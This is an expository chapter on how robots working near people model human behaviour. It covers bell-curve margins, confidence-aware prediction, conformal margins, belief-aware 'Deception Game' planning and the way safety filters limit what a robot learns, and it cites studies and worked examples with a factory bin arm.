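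Cheng, Murray and Burdick (2021), in *Limits of Probabilistic Safety Guarantees when Considering Human Uncertainty*, checked the bell curve against real drivers filmed by drones on German highways. They made the test easy by giving the model each driver's target lane and training it on similar situations. Even so, the bell curve was roughly right only for events with a probability of about 1% or more. For rarer events, the models in the study were often wrong by several orders of magnitude, and combining up to four bell curves didn't help. Drivers occasionally swerve out of their lane, and a curve fitted to ordinary driving predicts poorly how often that happens.

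The 99.7% margin relies on the bell curve being accurate for events rarer than 1%, and in this test it was not. Even if the percentage is correct, violations can happen more often than one might expect. Cheng and colleagues point out that a robot with a 99.9% chance of staying safe in every ten-second period would still have a violation about every three hours. At 99.7%, it would have one about every hour.

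### Noticing when the model stops working

A robot can also check its human model against what the person is doing now. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, did this with the same noisily rational model that the probing cars used, in which people usually choose high-scoring actions. They multiplied each score by a number β:

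P(action) ∝ e^(β × score)

The model predicts that the person will almost certainly take the best-scoring action when β is large, and that all actions are equally likely when β is zero. Fisac and colleagues treat β as a measure of how well the model explains the person's behavior at the moment, whereas researchers had usually treated it as a measure of how rational the person is. The robot updates its belief about β with Bayes' rule after every movement.

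Suppose the worker at the bin can reach for any of three compartments, and the model scores the usual one 1 point higher than each of the others. With β = 3, the model gives the usual compartment a 91% probability, and with β = 0 it gives each compartment a probability of one third. The robot starts out 90% sure that β is 3. The worker's hand then starts moving towards one of the other compartments.

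| Unexpected movements so far | Belief that β = 0 | Predicted chance that the next movement is not towards the usual compartment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 15% |
| One | 45% | 35% |
| Two | 86% | 58% |

After two surprises, the robot has nearly stopped relying on its model, even though it has not identified why the worker is behaving differently. Learning a better model would be much slower and could take hundreds of reaches. The real method tracks about ten values of β and gives older evidence less weight, so confidence in the model can recover once the person becomes predictable again.

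Fisac and colleagues demonstrated the method with a small drone flying through a room where a person was walking. The drone's planner accepted only paths with a predicted collision probability below 1%, and it added a worst-case allowance for how far the drone could stray from its path. In one example, the person walks around a coffee spill that the robot's model doesn't include. A model with fixed high confidence keeps predicting a straight walk to the goal, while the new method's predictions spread out as soon as the person turns. *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026) presents a faster, hardware-accelerated version.

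The robot becomes cautious only after the person has done something unexpected. That is soon enough if someone wanders off course over several seconds, but a hand that darts into the bin may hit the gripper before the robot has observed it twice. Even the most cautious setting, β = 0, is weaker than a worst-case guarantee because it treats a lunge at the robot as one of many equally likely movements. The estimated chance of a collision may therefore still be below 1%, in which case the planner will accept the path.

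The method also assumes that people don't react to the robot. This is cautious in one way, because the robot never relies on anyone to step aside. But while the arm is parked, the model can fit attentive and distracted workers equally well, so the robot's high confidence doesn't indicate what either will do when the arm moves.

#### Using confidence without relying on it

Confidence has a more limited role in *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (Borquez and Fisac, 2026). It only selects the filter's setting, on a range from permissive to cautious, and every setting is safe as long as the filter's physical assumptions hold. If confidence is too high, the robot may brake late and hard, but it keeps its safety guarantee.

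Their measure concerns the robot's driving policy, not a person. It falls when the robot's sensor readings differ from its training data. They tested it on a simulated racing car that had trained on gentle corners but had to take sharp ones. On a track with normal grip, the car crashed in 45 of 60 laps without a filter and in none with one. They then made the track slippery without updating the filter, so its guarantee no longer applied. The car crashed in 10 of 60 laps with the permissive setting. When it adjusted its setting, it finished all 60 laps and was half a second per lap faster than with the cautious setting.

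The car was partly lucky, because its confidence measure couldn't detect the loss of grip. Its confidence fell because the sharp corners were unfamiliar, and those happened to be the places where the lost grip mattered. It would have stayed confident on a slippery but familiar corner. Similarly, a robot that has worked beside the same person for a year may remain highly confident in its predictions when that person comes in exhausted.

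### Setting the margin from past errors

*Conformal prediction* avoids assumptions about the shape of the errors by setting the margin directly from a list of them. Suppose an engineer records 19 reaches by the worker and notes the largest gap between the hand's predicted and actual positions during each one. Sorted by size, the gaps in centimetres are:

1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 6, 7, 8, 9, 11, 14, 22

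To cover the next reach with a probability of at least 1 − α, the engineer uses the k-th smallest of the N errors as the margin, where

k = (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

For a probability of 90%, k is 20 × 0.9 = 18, so the margin is 14 cm. The rule works because, if the next reach is like the recorded ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in a combined ranking. In 18 cases out of 20, it is therefore no larger than the 18th error on the list. This holds however inaccurate the human model is, because a worse model produces larger errors and therefore a wider margin.

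For a 95% guarantee, the engineer has to set the margin to the largest of the 19 errors, 22 cm. For 99%, the rule requires the 20th-smallest error, but there are only 19, so no finite margin is large enough. The engineer would need at least 99 reaches for a 99% guarantee and 333 for 99.7%.

The 90% is also an average over all the lists the engineer might have recorded. With only 19 reaches, there is about an 8% chance that the margin covers less than 80% of future reaches. More data lowers that chance.

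Cheng and colleagues argue that robots whose mistakes could kill need a failure probability of about one in 100 million for each ten-second period, because human drivers already do better than one in 10 million. Under the conformal rule, reaching that probability would take about 100 million recorded reaches. Cheng and colleagues estimated from the highway data that learning such bounds would take trillions of kilometres of driving. For comparison, all the cars and trucks in the United States drove about 5 trillion kilometres in 2018. The paper also cites a mathematical lower bound showing that other methods of learning such bounds from data can't do much better. A conformal margin can support a claim of 99%, which is useful only when the remaining 1% would lead to something minor, such as a bump, rather than a death.

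#### When the robot changes the person

The ranking argument depends on *exchangeability*, which means that the next reach could just as well have come anywhere in the list. A robot can break this assumption by using the margin. Suppose the 19 reaches took place while the arm moved slowly. The 14 cm margin then lets the robot move faster and closer, and the worker starts to flinch in response. The predictions get worse, and 14 cm no longer covers 90% of reaches.

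Recording new reaches doesn't solve the problem. The larger errors lead to a larger margin, so the arm moves back and the worker stops flinching. The margin is then too large, but if the engineer reduces it, the flinching returns. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues call this a "chicken-and-egg" problem in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025).

One solution is to change the robot's behaviour in small steps. The robot starts with a margin large enough to be safe, such as 2 m around a pedestrian's predicted path. It repeats the same plan many times while the engineer records the prediction errors and uses them to calculate the conformal margin for that plan. Before the robot switches to a bolder plan, the engineer increases the margin by the furthest the change could shift the person's path. For example, if each extra metre per second of arm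 speed shifts a worker's hand by at most 0.5 m, speeding up by 0.1 m/s adds 5 cm, so a margin of 14 cm becomes 19 cm and is valid for the new speed. The engineer can then record new errors at that speed and perhaps reduce the margin again.

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues proved that this keeps the guarantee through every change of plan, and demonstrated it on a car with a pedestrian and on a quadcopter. The proof requires a known limit on how strongly the person's movements depend on the robot's. As with StageOpt's certified speeds, a worker who startles when the robot reaches a certain speed can exceed that limit. The robot also has to follow a fixed plan in each round, so it can't swerve when it sees the person do something odd.

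#### A margin that follows the situation

*Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control* (Gonzales, Mizuta and colleagues, 2026) deals with changing behaviour by giving recent data more weight. Its filter uses a control barrier function, which limits how fast the distance between the robot and a person may shrink. The filter calculates this limit using a prediction of how the person is about to move, and subtracts a margin λ in case the prediction is wrong.

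They choose λ by *conformal risk control*, a method related to conformal prediction that limits the average loss. The loss is the amount by which the filter's error exceeds λ, so an error within the margin counts as zero. They pick the smallest λ that keeps the weighted average loss, plus a correction for limited data, at or below 0.01. If the average loss is at most 0.01, at most 1% of cases can have a loss greater than 1, so a margin of λ + 1 covers the filter's error with at least 99% probability.

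When the data are not exchangeable, the limit on the average loss becomes 0.01 plus a drift term that measures how much the present differs from the recorded past. Gonzales and colleagues say this term is hard to calculate but probably small if behaviour changes gradually. Nobody can check the guarantee without knowing the drift term, which may be largest when a person first reacts to the robot.

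A small neural network predicts the right margin from the situation, including the distance between robot and person. It was trained on margins calculated for many simulated encounters, then tested in two settings. In the first, one person walked straight towards the robot and passed it on a random side. In the second, the robot crossed a crowd generated by a neural network trained on recordings of real pedestrians.

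| Filter | Collisions, one person | Goal reached, one person | Collisions, crowd | Goal reached, crowd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No margin for prediction errors | 16% | 100% | 38.8% | 96.4% |
| Fixed conformal margin | 0% | 14% | 10.2% | 31.6% |
| Margin that follows the situation | 2% | 78% | 3.0% | 84.8% |

Adjusting the margin was worthwhile. With a fixed margin, the robot rarely reached its goal, and in the crowd it had more collisions than with the adjustable one. But even with the adjustable margin, the robot hit someone in 3% of its trips, which makes it unfit to move among people. Gonzales and colleagues acknowledge that it missed its 99% safety target, and they blame errors in the network that predicts the margin. The target was also weaker than it looks, because it applied to each step of a tenth of a second. If each step carried an independent 1% risk, an encounter of 80 steps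 would have a 55% chance of at least one violation.

The method doesn't solve the chicken-and-egg problem either. Gonzales and colleagues calibrated the margins with a robot that used one filter, then ran the robot with a more cautious filter, and people might react differently to that. The pedestrian recordings included no robot, so the simulated crowd could not show reactions specific to robots. The theory allows for a human model that includes such reactions, but the tests did not use one.

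### Planning for what the robot will learn

All these filters use only what the robot knows now. A robot that expects to know more in half a second can take some actions that would otherwise be too risky, as long as it will still have time to escape if it learns that the person is dangerous. *Deception Game* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) presents a planner that takes this into account.

The main example is an autonomous car approaching a person who is crossing the road. The person may be a pedestrian, who can move across the road at up to 2 m/s in either direction, or a Segway rider, who can move at up to 8 m/s but only in one direction. A worst-case filter would always have to allow for 8 m/s. The new planner ignores a type of person while the probability the car assigns to that type is below a threshold, such as 20%. If the car assigns a 90% probability to the person being a pedestrian,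 it needs to allow for only 2 m of movement in the next second instead of 8 m.

By itself, this would be reckless, because the belief could be wrong. So the planner also predicts how the belief will change. It extends Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, the game against a perfect opponent, by including the car's belief b in the state. Leaving out the part about reaching the destination, the rule is:

V(x, b) = min { ℓ(x), max_u min_{d ∈ D(x, b)} V(x′, b′) }

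As before, V is the smallest future margin, ℓ is the current margin, u is the robot's action and d is the person's movement. D(x, b) is the set of movements the robot considers possible given its belief, and b′ is the belief after the robot has seen the movement. If the person begins to move like a Segway rider, b′ shifts towards "Segway" and the faster movements return to the set. The car may therefore approach only if it can still get away after that happens.

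The imaginary opponent can exploit the car's belief about the person as well as the car's position. In one simulation, the person alternated between movements typical of a pedestrian and of a Segway rider, which kept the car unsure which it faced for over four seconds. The car then turned left to find out. The person's move to block it showed that they were a pedestrian, and the car turned right and passed safely. As in implicit dual control, the car probed without a bonus for gathering information, because it needed the information to pass safely.

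#### The assumption behind the guarantee

The planner's guarantee depends on an assumption that Hu and colleagues call the *inference hypothesis*, which is that every movement a person makes fits at least one type the robot currently considers likely enough to guard against. Cheng and colleagues had suggested a similar solution to the data problem, in which engineers assume that people follow certain rules, such as not pretending to yield and then speeding up.

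People can make such rules fail without meaning to. Suppose the arm at the bin uses a threshold of 5% and starts by assigning equal probability to the worker being attentive or distracted. If the worker gives way three times in a row, the probability of "distracted" falls to 3.6%, and the filter stops guarding against movements that only a distracted worker would make. But at 3.6%, one in 28 workers who give way three times is distracted, and an attentive worker may stop paying attention before the next reach.

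Hu and colleagues first tested a simplified version of the road crossing, small enough for a computer to solve the game very accurately. They ran 1,000 trials in which the person stayed within the bounds of the hypothesis and 1,000 in which the person sometimes acted like a type whose probability had fallen as low as 5%, below the 20% threshold.

| Planner | Failures, person within the bounds | Average time to finish, within the bounds | Failures, person outside the bounds |
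|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts the likeliest type | 11% | 4.49 s | 16.4% |
| Ignores types that are unlikely now | 3.1% | 5.20 s | 3.7% |
| Guards against every type | 0% | 6.27 s | 0% |
| Deception Game | 0% | 4.73 s | 3.3% |

Within the bounds, the new planner was as safe as the fully cautious one and about a quarter faster. Outside them, it was barely safer than the planner that ignores unlikely types. The fully cautious planner still had no failures, because it didn't depend on the belief.

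#### When the game is too large to solve

The full problem has 18 variables, including the car's beliefs about nine places the person might be heading for. That is far too many to solve exactly, so Hu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train neural networks to approximate the solution. They again ran 1,000 trials for each kind of simulated person. A failure means the car hit the person or left the road, and "unfinished" includes failures and trials that took longer than ten seconds.

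| Simulated person | Deception Game: failures | Deception Game: unfinished | Fully cautious: failures | Fully cautious: unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploits the car's belief, within the bounds | 5.7% | 5.9% | 22.3% | 84.6% |
| Exploits the car's belief, outside the bounds | 36.4% | 36.4% | 8.1% | 84.4% |
| Tries to collide but ignores the belief | 1% | 1.5% | 7.4% | 81.2% |
| Walks to a goal, with some randomness | 0.5% | 0.7% | 5.2% | 54.5% |

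The new planner did very well against the person who simply walked to a goal, the closest of the four to a real pedestrian. The fully cautious car usually ran out of time before getting past, whichever person it faced. Neither car had a real guarantee, because the networks only approximate the solution. That is why even the fully cautious car had failures, and the new planner failed in 5.7% of trials even though the person behaved as the planner assumed.

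When a hostile person broke the assumption, the new planner's failure rate rose more than sixfold to 36.4%, and the fully cautious car was much safer. A worker who looks up from a phone at the wrong moment could accidentally move the same way a hostile person would, so the result is a fair indication of how badly things can go. It isn't an estimate of how often they will, because hardly any pedestrian tries to deceive a car.

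A wrong belief doesn't always lead to a crash. In one further example, the car began 92% sure that the person would not cross the road, and its belief in every other destination was below the threshold. The person crossed anyway and then abruptly turned back, which broke the assumption. With the new planner, the car updated its belief in time and got past. It hit the person when it used a planner that trusted the most likely type or one that ignored unlikely types. With the fully cautious planner, it stopped and never got through.

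#### Which failures come from wrong beliefs?

Hu (2026), in *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference*, measured how often wrong beliefs caused failures in the same 18-variable road crossing. He simulated 20,000 encounters with a deceptive person, all starting from states that the filter classed as safe. The person moved outside the bounds set by the robot's belief in 475 encounters, and 338 of those (71%) ended in failure. In the other 19,525, the person stayed within them, and 100 (about 0.5%) ended in failure. Wrong beliefs caused most of the failures, though the neural-network approximation also caused some.

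Using a conformal method, Hu could certify a safety level of 97.34% from the 438 failures. To raise it, he trained a second network to predict from the starting situation whether the car would misjudge the person, rather than take the usual approach of making the filter more cautious everywhere. The network flagged just under 5% of situations, in which the car would hand over to a human driver or switch to a more conservative filter. The car failed in 107 of 20,000 new encounters from the remaining situations, which raised the certified level to 99.21%. It had misjudged the person in 101 of those failures.

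The certificate applies only to encounters with the simulated opponent that Hu used. He expects less aggressive people to cause no more failures than this opponent, which is reasonable but not part of the proof. The certificate also assumes that the filter's actions don't change how encounters unfold, even though this kind of planner is meant to account for how people and robots affect each other. Hu acknowledges this problem and cites work by Mirzaeedodangeh's group as a possible solution.

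### Which mistakes each method survives

A human model can be wrong in several ways, and each method protects people against only some of them.

| Method | Mistakes it can survive | Mistakes that defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Three-standard-deviation margin | Large prediction errors, if the robot knows how large they are | Underestimated errors, or rare movements that don't fit a bell curve |
| Confidence-aware prediction | A model that stops fitting the person gradually | A sudden movement, or a reaction to the robot that the person has not yet had reason to show |
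| Conformal margin | A poor model, and errors of any shape | Behaviour that differs from the recorded data, including changes the robot causes |
| Deception Game | A belief that is wrong at first, and even deliberate deception within the bounds | A movement that fits only types the robot has stopped guarding against |

For every method, the last column includes some form of sudden, unusual reaction by a person close to the robot. A cautious robot collects less data on this problem than on any other, so an engineer can't assume that more learning will solve it.

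The robot can still use what it has learned, as long as a separate limit covers the cases where its prediction is wrong. Hu suggests switching to a conservative filter when the belief seems unreliable, but this works only if the robot detects the problem in time, which a limit that is always on doesn't require. At the bin, the 3 kg arm could move no faster than 0.32 m/s wherever it might trap the worker's hand, and use its human model only to decide when to reach. A good model will make contact rare, and any contact that follows a wrong prediction will be at a speed that the force limits already allow.

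## How much does safety slow down learning?

A speed limit that is always on protects the worker from the robot's wrong predictions, but it also prevents the robot from observing how the worker reacts to faster motion. How much this slows learning depends mainly on whether people already react to the robot at the distances and speeds the limit allows.

### The same robot with and without a filter

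Pandya and Liu measured safety's effect on learning most directly, by running each simulated robot with and without its safety filter. Nobody gets hurt in a simulated collision, so they could let the unfiltered robot come too close and see what it learned.

An equation determines how the simulated person moves, and a number in it, γ, sets how strongly the robot repels the person. The robot knows the general form of the equation. At each time step, it compares its prediction with the person's actual movement and adjusts its estimates of the equation's values in proportion to the error. Pandya and Liu averaged their results over ten randomly chosen sets of starting positions and goals.

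The three strategies are called "risk-seeking", "risk-neutral" and "risk-averse", but the "risk" is the chance of mispredicting the person's position, not the chance of injuring them. The risk-seeking robot picks the movement that will leave it most uncertain about the person two steps later, to try to reduce that uncertainty afterwards. The risk-averse robot picks the movement that will leave it least uncertain. The risk-neutral robot learns passively.

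The table shows how often the filter intervened in an encounter of 100 steps.

| What the robot was unsure about | Seeking | Neutral | Avoiding |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the person moves anyway (intrinsic) | 4.6 | 5.2 | 4.6 |
| How the person reacts to the robot (interactive) | 19.7 | 6.3 | 0.9 |
| Both | 13.2 | 7.0 | 4.5 |
| Both, with a neural network as the human model | 7.2 | 4.2 | 4.6 |

With intrinsic uncertainty, where all three robots learned equally well, the filter made no difference to their learning either.

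With interactive uncertainty, the filter slightly raised the held-out error of all three robots and affected the seeking robot most. It changed that robot's path drastically because the robot kept trying to stay close to the person. It hardly changed the paths of the neutral robot or the avoiding robot, which moved away from the person anyway. The seeking robot still learned the human model that generalised best, but the filter reduced the advantage of exploring.

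#### When the filter costs nothing

The results above are for γ = 30, where the person barely reacted until the robot was inside the minimum distance. With γ = 70, the person reacted from further away, and the filter did not significantly change what any of the three robots learned.

Engineers can make a robot noticeable from farther away. For example, an arm that makes a sound or shows a light before it moves might get a reaction from a metre away. But the robot would then learn how the worker responds to the signal, which may differ from how they respond to an arm already at their wrist.

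#### Neural networks

In the neural-network version, the researchers first trained the network on simulated people with γ at 50, then adapted it to a person with γ at 30 by updating only its last layer, a common way to adjust a trained network quickly. The seeking robot again ended with the best model and the avoiding robot with the worst. The filter made both models worse, especially the seeking robot's.

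The network's held-out error rose slightly during the encounter, because the network fitted itself to the latest observations and lost some of what it had learned in training. The equation-based model didn't have this problem, because a correction that improved its predictions in one place also improved them elsewhere. More data from one encounter can therefore make a neural network's predictions worse in other situations, whatever the filter does, and an engineer who saw the held-out error rise might mistakenly blame the filter.

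#### Does better knowledge give the robot more room?

The filter's margin grows with the robot's uncertainty about the person, so the filter should restrict the robot less as it learns more about them. Pandya and Liu checked this by estimating how many states the robot could safely reach in its next step.

When the person reacted from far away, the seeking robot had more room than the neutral one, even though it stayed close to the person. It had no such advantage when the person reacted only at close range. The avoiding robot also had plenty of room, because it was far from the person. So exploration gave the robot more freedom only when the filter had not held back its learning. Pandya and Liu call this analysis preliminary.

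The experiments tested one kind of simulated person in short encounters, so the effects may differ in size in a factory. The seeking and avoiding strategies were also too slow to compute for real-time use around people.

### Why filters can speed up other kinds of learning

Robots that learn a task, rather than a model of humans, often benefit from a safety filter. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) notes that training with a filter has been found to help robots learn from fewer trials, because they explore only safe states, and occasionally to improve their final performance. For example, Thumm and Althoff's robot arm learned to go around a person only when it had a filter.

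*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a robot can eventually reach the best policy the safety constraint allows, even when all its actions pass through the same safety filter during and after training.

A robot whose filter will never change has little need to learn about situations the filter prevents. An arm that learns to pick up screws doesn't need to know what happens after a collision, because the filter will always prevent one. Likewise, if the arm at the bin will always be limited to 0.32 m/s, it has little use for knowing how a worker reacts to it moving at 1 m/s.

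If a manager later raises the limit, the robot will need to know about conditions that its filter kept it from exploring. The proof doesn't cover that case, because the robot would no longer be working under the filter it trained with. The worker can also create such conditions, for example by leaning over the arm. An engineer should therefore ask whether the robot will ever have to work in conditions that its filter kept it from observing.

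### A few risky probes or many safe ones

A robot that must keep its distance from people can try to compensate for weaker evidence by collecting more. Whether this is safer depends on the total risk of all the probes it needs.

In the bin example, where all the figures are invented, an attentive worker moves their hand aside for a near probe 90% of the time and a distracted worker 30% of the time. If the arm instead makes a small movement from further away, an attentive worker moves their hand aside 60% of the time and a distracted worker 50% of the time.

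If a worker gives way to a near probe, the odds that the worker is attentive triple, because attentive workers give way 90% of the time and inattentive workers 30%. If the worker carries on, the odds fall to a seventh of their previous value, because attentive workers carry on 10% of the time and inattentive workers 70%. After a distant probe, the odds rise or fall by a fifth.

Suppose the robot starts with even odds and needs odds of 19 to 1, which is a probability of 95%. To add up evidence instead of multiplying it, take logarithms. If the worker really is attentive, the average evidence from one probe is:

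near: 0.9 ln 3 + 0.1 ln(1/7) = 0.794

distant: 0.6 ln 1.2 + 0.4 ln 0.8 = 0.0201

The robot needs a total of ln 19 = 2.94, which takes about 4 near probes (2.94 ÷ 0.794 = 3.7) or about 146 distant ones. A distracted worker requires about 3 near probes or 144 distant ones. These numbers are typical, and a particular worker may require more or fewer.

Now suppose that each near probe has a 1 in 10,000 chance of ending in harmful contact.

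| Type of probe | Contact risk per probe | Probes needed | Total contact risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 1 in 10,000 | 4 | 4 in 10,000 |
| Distant | 1 in 1,000,000 | 146 | about 1.5 in 10,000 |
| Distant | 1 in 100,000 | 146 | about 15 in 10,000 |

Probing from a distance is safer overall if each distant probe is a hundred times safer than a near one. If each is only ten times safer, probing from a distance is nearly four times as dangerous overall as probing up close. The two approaches are equally risky when a distant probe has a contact risk of about 1 in 365,000.

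A rule that limits only the risk of each action would always favour the distant probe, so an engineer should limit the total risk, including the risk from repeated probing. A person's attention changes from day to day. If the robot has to test it again at the start of each of 250 shifts a year, the chance of at least one harmful contact in the year is about 10% with near probes. With distant probes, it is about 4% at the lower risk and 31% at the higher one.

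An engineer may not know which row of the table applies. At one probe a minute, a contact risk of 1 in 100,000 per probe would produce about one contact in 208 eight-hour shifts. A month without an accident would therefore be almost no help in telling whether the true risk was that high or ten times lower.

Distant probing is also slow. At one probe a minute, 146 probes take nearly two and a half hours, and the worker may have stopped paying attention by then. If so, the early reactions would no longer reflect the worker's current attention, and the robot might never reach 95% confidence about it, however long it kept probing.

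How badly a contact hurts matters as much as how likely it is. Four near probes with a light, padded arm below the force limits might cause a harmless bump, while a distant probe by a heavy mobile robot could end with the robot falling on someone. The engineer should multiply each probability by the expected harm before comparing totals. If neither total is acceptable, the robot should forgo the information and wait until the bin is clear.

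### Exploring only when there is room

The table assigns the same risk to every near probe, but the same movement can be harmless in one situation and dangerous in another. A driver who starts to change lanes well ahead of another car gives its driver time to respond. Chen, Hsu and Lee (2018), in *Guided Exploration of Human Intentions for Human-Robot Interaction*, taught a simulated car to distinguish such situations by showing it where a careful driver had acted.

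The researchers recorded ten licensed drivers in a driving simulator. Each drove eight times in an aggressive style and eight times in a conservative one, which produced 160 encounters. One of the experimenters controlled the "robot" car and drove carefully. The researchers built a human model for each style from the participants' driving. They used the experimenter's driving to estimate how safe each action was for the robot to try in each situation.

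The robot gets a bonus for any action that it expects to change its belief about the other driver. The researchers multiply this bonus by a safety score:

score = (0.05 + n) / (5.05 + n)

Here n is the number of times the careful driver took that action in that situation. If the driver never took it, the score is about 1%, so the robot has almost no incentive to explore there. After 5 examples the score is 50%, and after 20 it is 80%.

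Chen and colleagues compared this guided robot with an unguided one that received the full bonus, and with one that received no bonus. They ran 200 simulated encounters in each of six scenarios. Three left the robot room to explore, and in the other three it started close to the other car and at high speed. They counted a near miss whenever the cars would have collided within one second at their current speeds.

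When there was room, both exploring robots reached their goals significantly faster than the one without a bonus, and the near-miss rate was below 0.02. When there was no room, the unguided robot was still faster but had many near misses. At the intersection, its near-miss rate was above 0.35, the researchers' figure for daily traffic, which is based on a 1972 study of films from an urban intersection. The guided robot had significantly fewer near misses than the unguided robot in all three dangerous scenarios, even though the researchers had tuned the size of the bonus to suit the unguided robot.

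Safety slowed the guided robot's learning in the dangerous version of the lane change. Its belief about the other driver's style took longer to settle, and it usually waited for the other car to pass. When there was room, it identified the style quickly. Learning mostly when there is room makes sense if the robot often has room, but at a busy bin it may hardly ever have any.

A robot that followed a simple rule did much worse. It always explored for its first two steps, then waited if the other driver did not slow down. It also had many near misses in the dangerous scenarios, because two steps of exploring were enough to put it at risk of a collision.

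The safety score can't distinguish an action that the careful driver avoided from one that the driver never had occasion to try. This makes the robot too cautious in unusual situations, which is better than making it too bold. A more serious weakness is that a large enough bonus can outweigh the score, just as it can outweigh a weighted penalty. Chen and colleagues proved that the guided robot eventually does nearly as well as possible, but their proof uses a bonus divided by the smallest safety score. If that score is 1%, the bonus becomes a hundred times larger and cancels the guidance. Their experiments instead used a bonus chosen by testing, so the proof doesn't cover the robot that had the low near-miss rates.

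A near-miss rate of 0.35 is also a very lenient standard, since it would mean a near miss in about one encounter out of three. No crashes occurred in the tests, but the other drivers were the models built from the recordings, so no real person had to react to the exploring robot.

### Planning with the filter in mind

Some of the slowdown from a safety filter comes from planners that don't account for it. Such a planner might choose an efficient path that the filter then interrupts with hard braking. The robot loses time and misses whatever it would have observed on the planned path.

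Hu and colleagues' SHARP planner (2021) accounts for the filter when planning, without changing the filter. It samples possible movements by the human driver and checks whether each one would trigger the filter. If one would, the planner adds a penalty for the emergency manoeuvre and looks for a path that makes the manoeuvre less likely.

The researchers tested SHARP on highway overtaking and on an intersection, using 50 recorded human trajectories for each. All the planners used the same filter and the same way of inferring what the driver wanted. SHARP improved performance by at least 16% on average over a planner that left safety entirely to the filter. On the highway, it also triggered the filter less often than a planner that tried to avoid collisions but didn't anticipate the filter. In one run, SHARP stayed behind the human's car without triggering the filter, then overtook once the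 human had moved to the right lane. Computing a plan took 60 milliseconds on average on a laptop, well within the simulation's 0.2-second time step.

SHARP doesn't probe the human, however. To save computing time, it assumes that the human won't react to the robot, which implies that any two robot movements would reveal the same information. It still outperformed the other planners when the researchers replaced the recordings with a simulated driver who did react. The tests measured driving performance and how often the filter intervened, but not how good the human model became.

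In *Active Uncertainty Reduction for Safe and Efficient Interaction Planning* (2023), Hu, Isele and colleagues combined an improved version of this idea with implicit dual control. Such a planner can look for informative actions that the filter is unlikely to interrupt. They tested it in driving simulations and on real cars at one-tenth scale. *DualShield* (2026) also brings the filter into planning. It uses the values from a Hamilton-Jacobi calculation first to steer the planner towards safe manoeuvres and then to check the result. It has so far been tested only in simulated driving.

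Planning ahead can avoid wasted attempts, but it can't reveal a reaction that happens only inside the forbidden area.

### What the missing knowledge is worth

Slower learning matters only if the knowledge would be useful. *Robots that Learn to Safely Influence via Prediction-Informed Reach-Avoid Dynamic Games* (Pandya, Liu and Bajcsy, 2024) measures how much a robot gains from knowing how people react to it. In the simulation, a robot arm and a human arm each reach for one of four objects, two mugs and two bottles. If the robot goes for a bottle, the simulated person tends to switch to a mug.

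One study compared three safety policies in 1,000 trials each. The first uses no predictions and guards against every movement the person could make. The second guards against movements that are likely according to a model that assumes the person does not react to the robot. The third, SLIDE, uses a model that predicts the person's movements from the robot's plan.

| Policy | Collisions | Reached an object | Average time |
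|---|---|---|---|
| Guards against everything | 1.4% | 97.0% | 2.6 s |
| Predicts the person without reactions | 1.5% | 98.0% | 2.5 s |
| SLIDE | 1.9% | 98.1% | 1.9 s |

Knowing how the person moved in general saved almost no time. Knowing how they reacted to the robot cut the average time by about a quarter, because the robot could choose an object that would lead the person out of its way. In this task, the most valuable knowledge was also the hardest to collect safely. SLIDE had four more collisions per thousand trials than the second policy, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

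The researchers trained the robot's model in advance on simulated encounters, so the robot didn't collect this knowledge by exploring. Only 2,457 of the 14,000 moments in the test data (18%) came from around the times when the person was changing their mind, and the prediction errors were largest at those moments. So even with no filter to block them, the most informative observations may be a small part of what a robot records.

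SLIDE's collision rate stayed at 1.8% with a simulated person whose goal never changed, but rose to 3.8% with one who always went for the robot's apparent target. None of the policies had a collision rate low enough for an arm that could injure someone.

### Few measurements with real people

Nobody seems to have repeated Pandya and Liu's comparison in experiments with real people. Several studies have come close, but they mostly report how well people and robots worked together or how accurately the robot judged people, not how much learning a filter prevented.

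In *Towards Proactive Safe Human-Robot Collaborations via Data-Efficient Conditional Behavior Prediction* (2023), Pandya, Wang and colleagues had 21 people collect diamonds on a screen with a virtual robot while a camera tracked each player's hand. One version of the robot always went for the nearest diamond. Another inferred which diamond the player wanted and chose a different one. A third also predicted how the player would respond to its own choice.

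| Robot | Goals reached with simulated people | Goals reached with real people |
|---|---|---|
| Goes for the nearest | 5.4 | 18.9 |
| Infers the person's goal | 5.6 | 15.2 |
| Also predicts reactions | 7.5 | 17.1 |

The simulated games were shorter, so only the order within each column is meaningful. The robot that predicted reactions did best with simulated people, half of whom, on average, would not change their goal. Real people did best with the simplest robot, probably because they could easily tell what it would do and plan around it. This difference is a reason to be cautious about every simulated result in this area, including the finding that the seeking robot learns most. Real people also learn about the robot, and one that keeps changing its path to gather information may be harder for them to predict.

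The researchers counted 13 collisions in 63 minutes of play, or about one every five minutes. These were harmless because they happened on a screen. More than 99.9% of the 37,800 time steps were free of collisions, but that percentage is high partly because each step lasted only a tenth of a second.

People also find it hard to probe safely. Ji and colleagues asked their 20 participants to work out the personality of another figure in an on-screen crowd by moving near it for 50 seconds. All of them approached the figure, much as the probing robot did, and 40% caused more than three collisions. The researchers tested only the toned-down robot on these participants, not the original version, so the study can't show how much the gentler behaviour reduced accuracy.

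*Safe and Efficient Robot Action Planning in the Presence of Unconcerned Humans* (2025) comes closer to a physical test. A robot tracked a walking person's legs with a laser scanner as the two moved towards each other, and it learned how concerned the person was about danger. It became more certain about the future movements of both concerned and unconcerned people while keeping to a safe path. With an unconcerned person, it had to deviate 62% further from its shortest path, and this loss of efficiency remained after the robot had learned what kind of person it was facing.

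All these encounters were short. Pandya's (2025) doctoral thesis, *Influence-Aware Safety for Human-Robot Interaction*, continues this line of work but also focuses on single interactions and leaves repeated ones to future research.

Pandya and Liu removed the safety filter in simulation, but researchers can't do that around real people. They could instead compare two safe filters, such as limits of 0.2 m/s and 0.32 m/s for the 3 kg arm, and test the human model learned under each on the same new encounters. If the slower arm learned an equally good model, the stricter limit would have had little effect on learning in that range.

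## How much can a robot learn without testing people?

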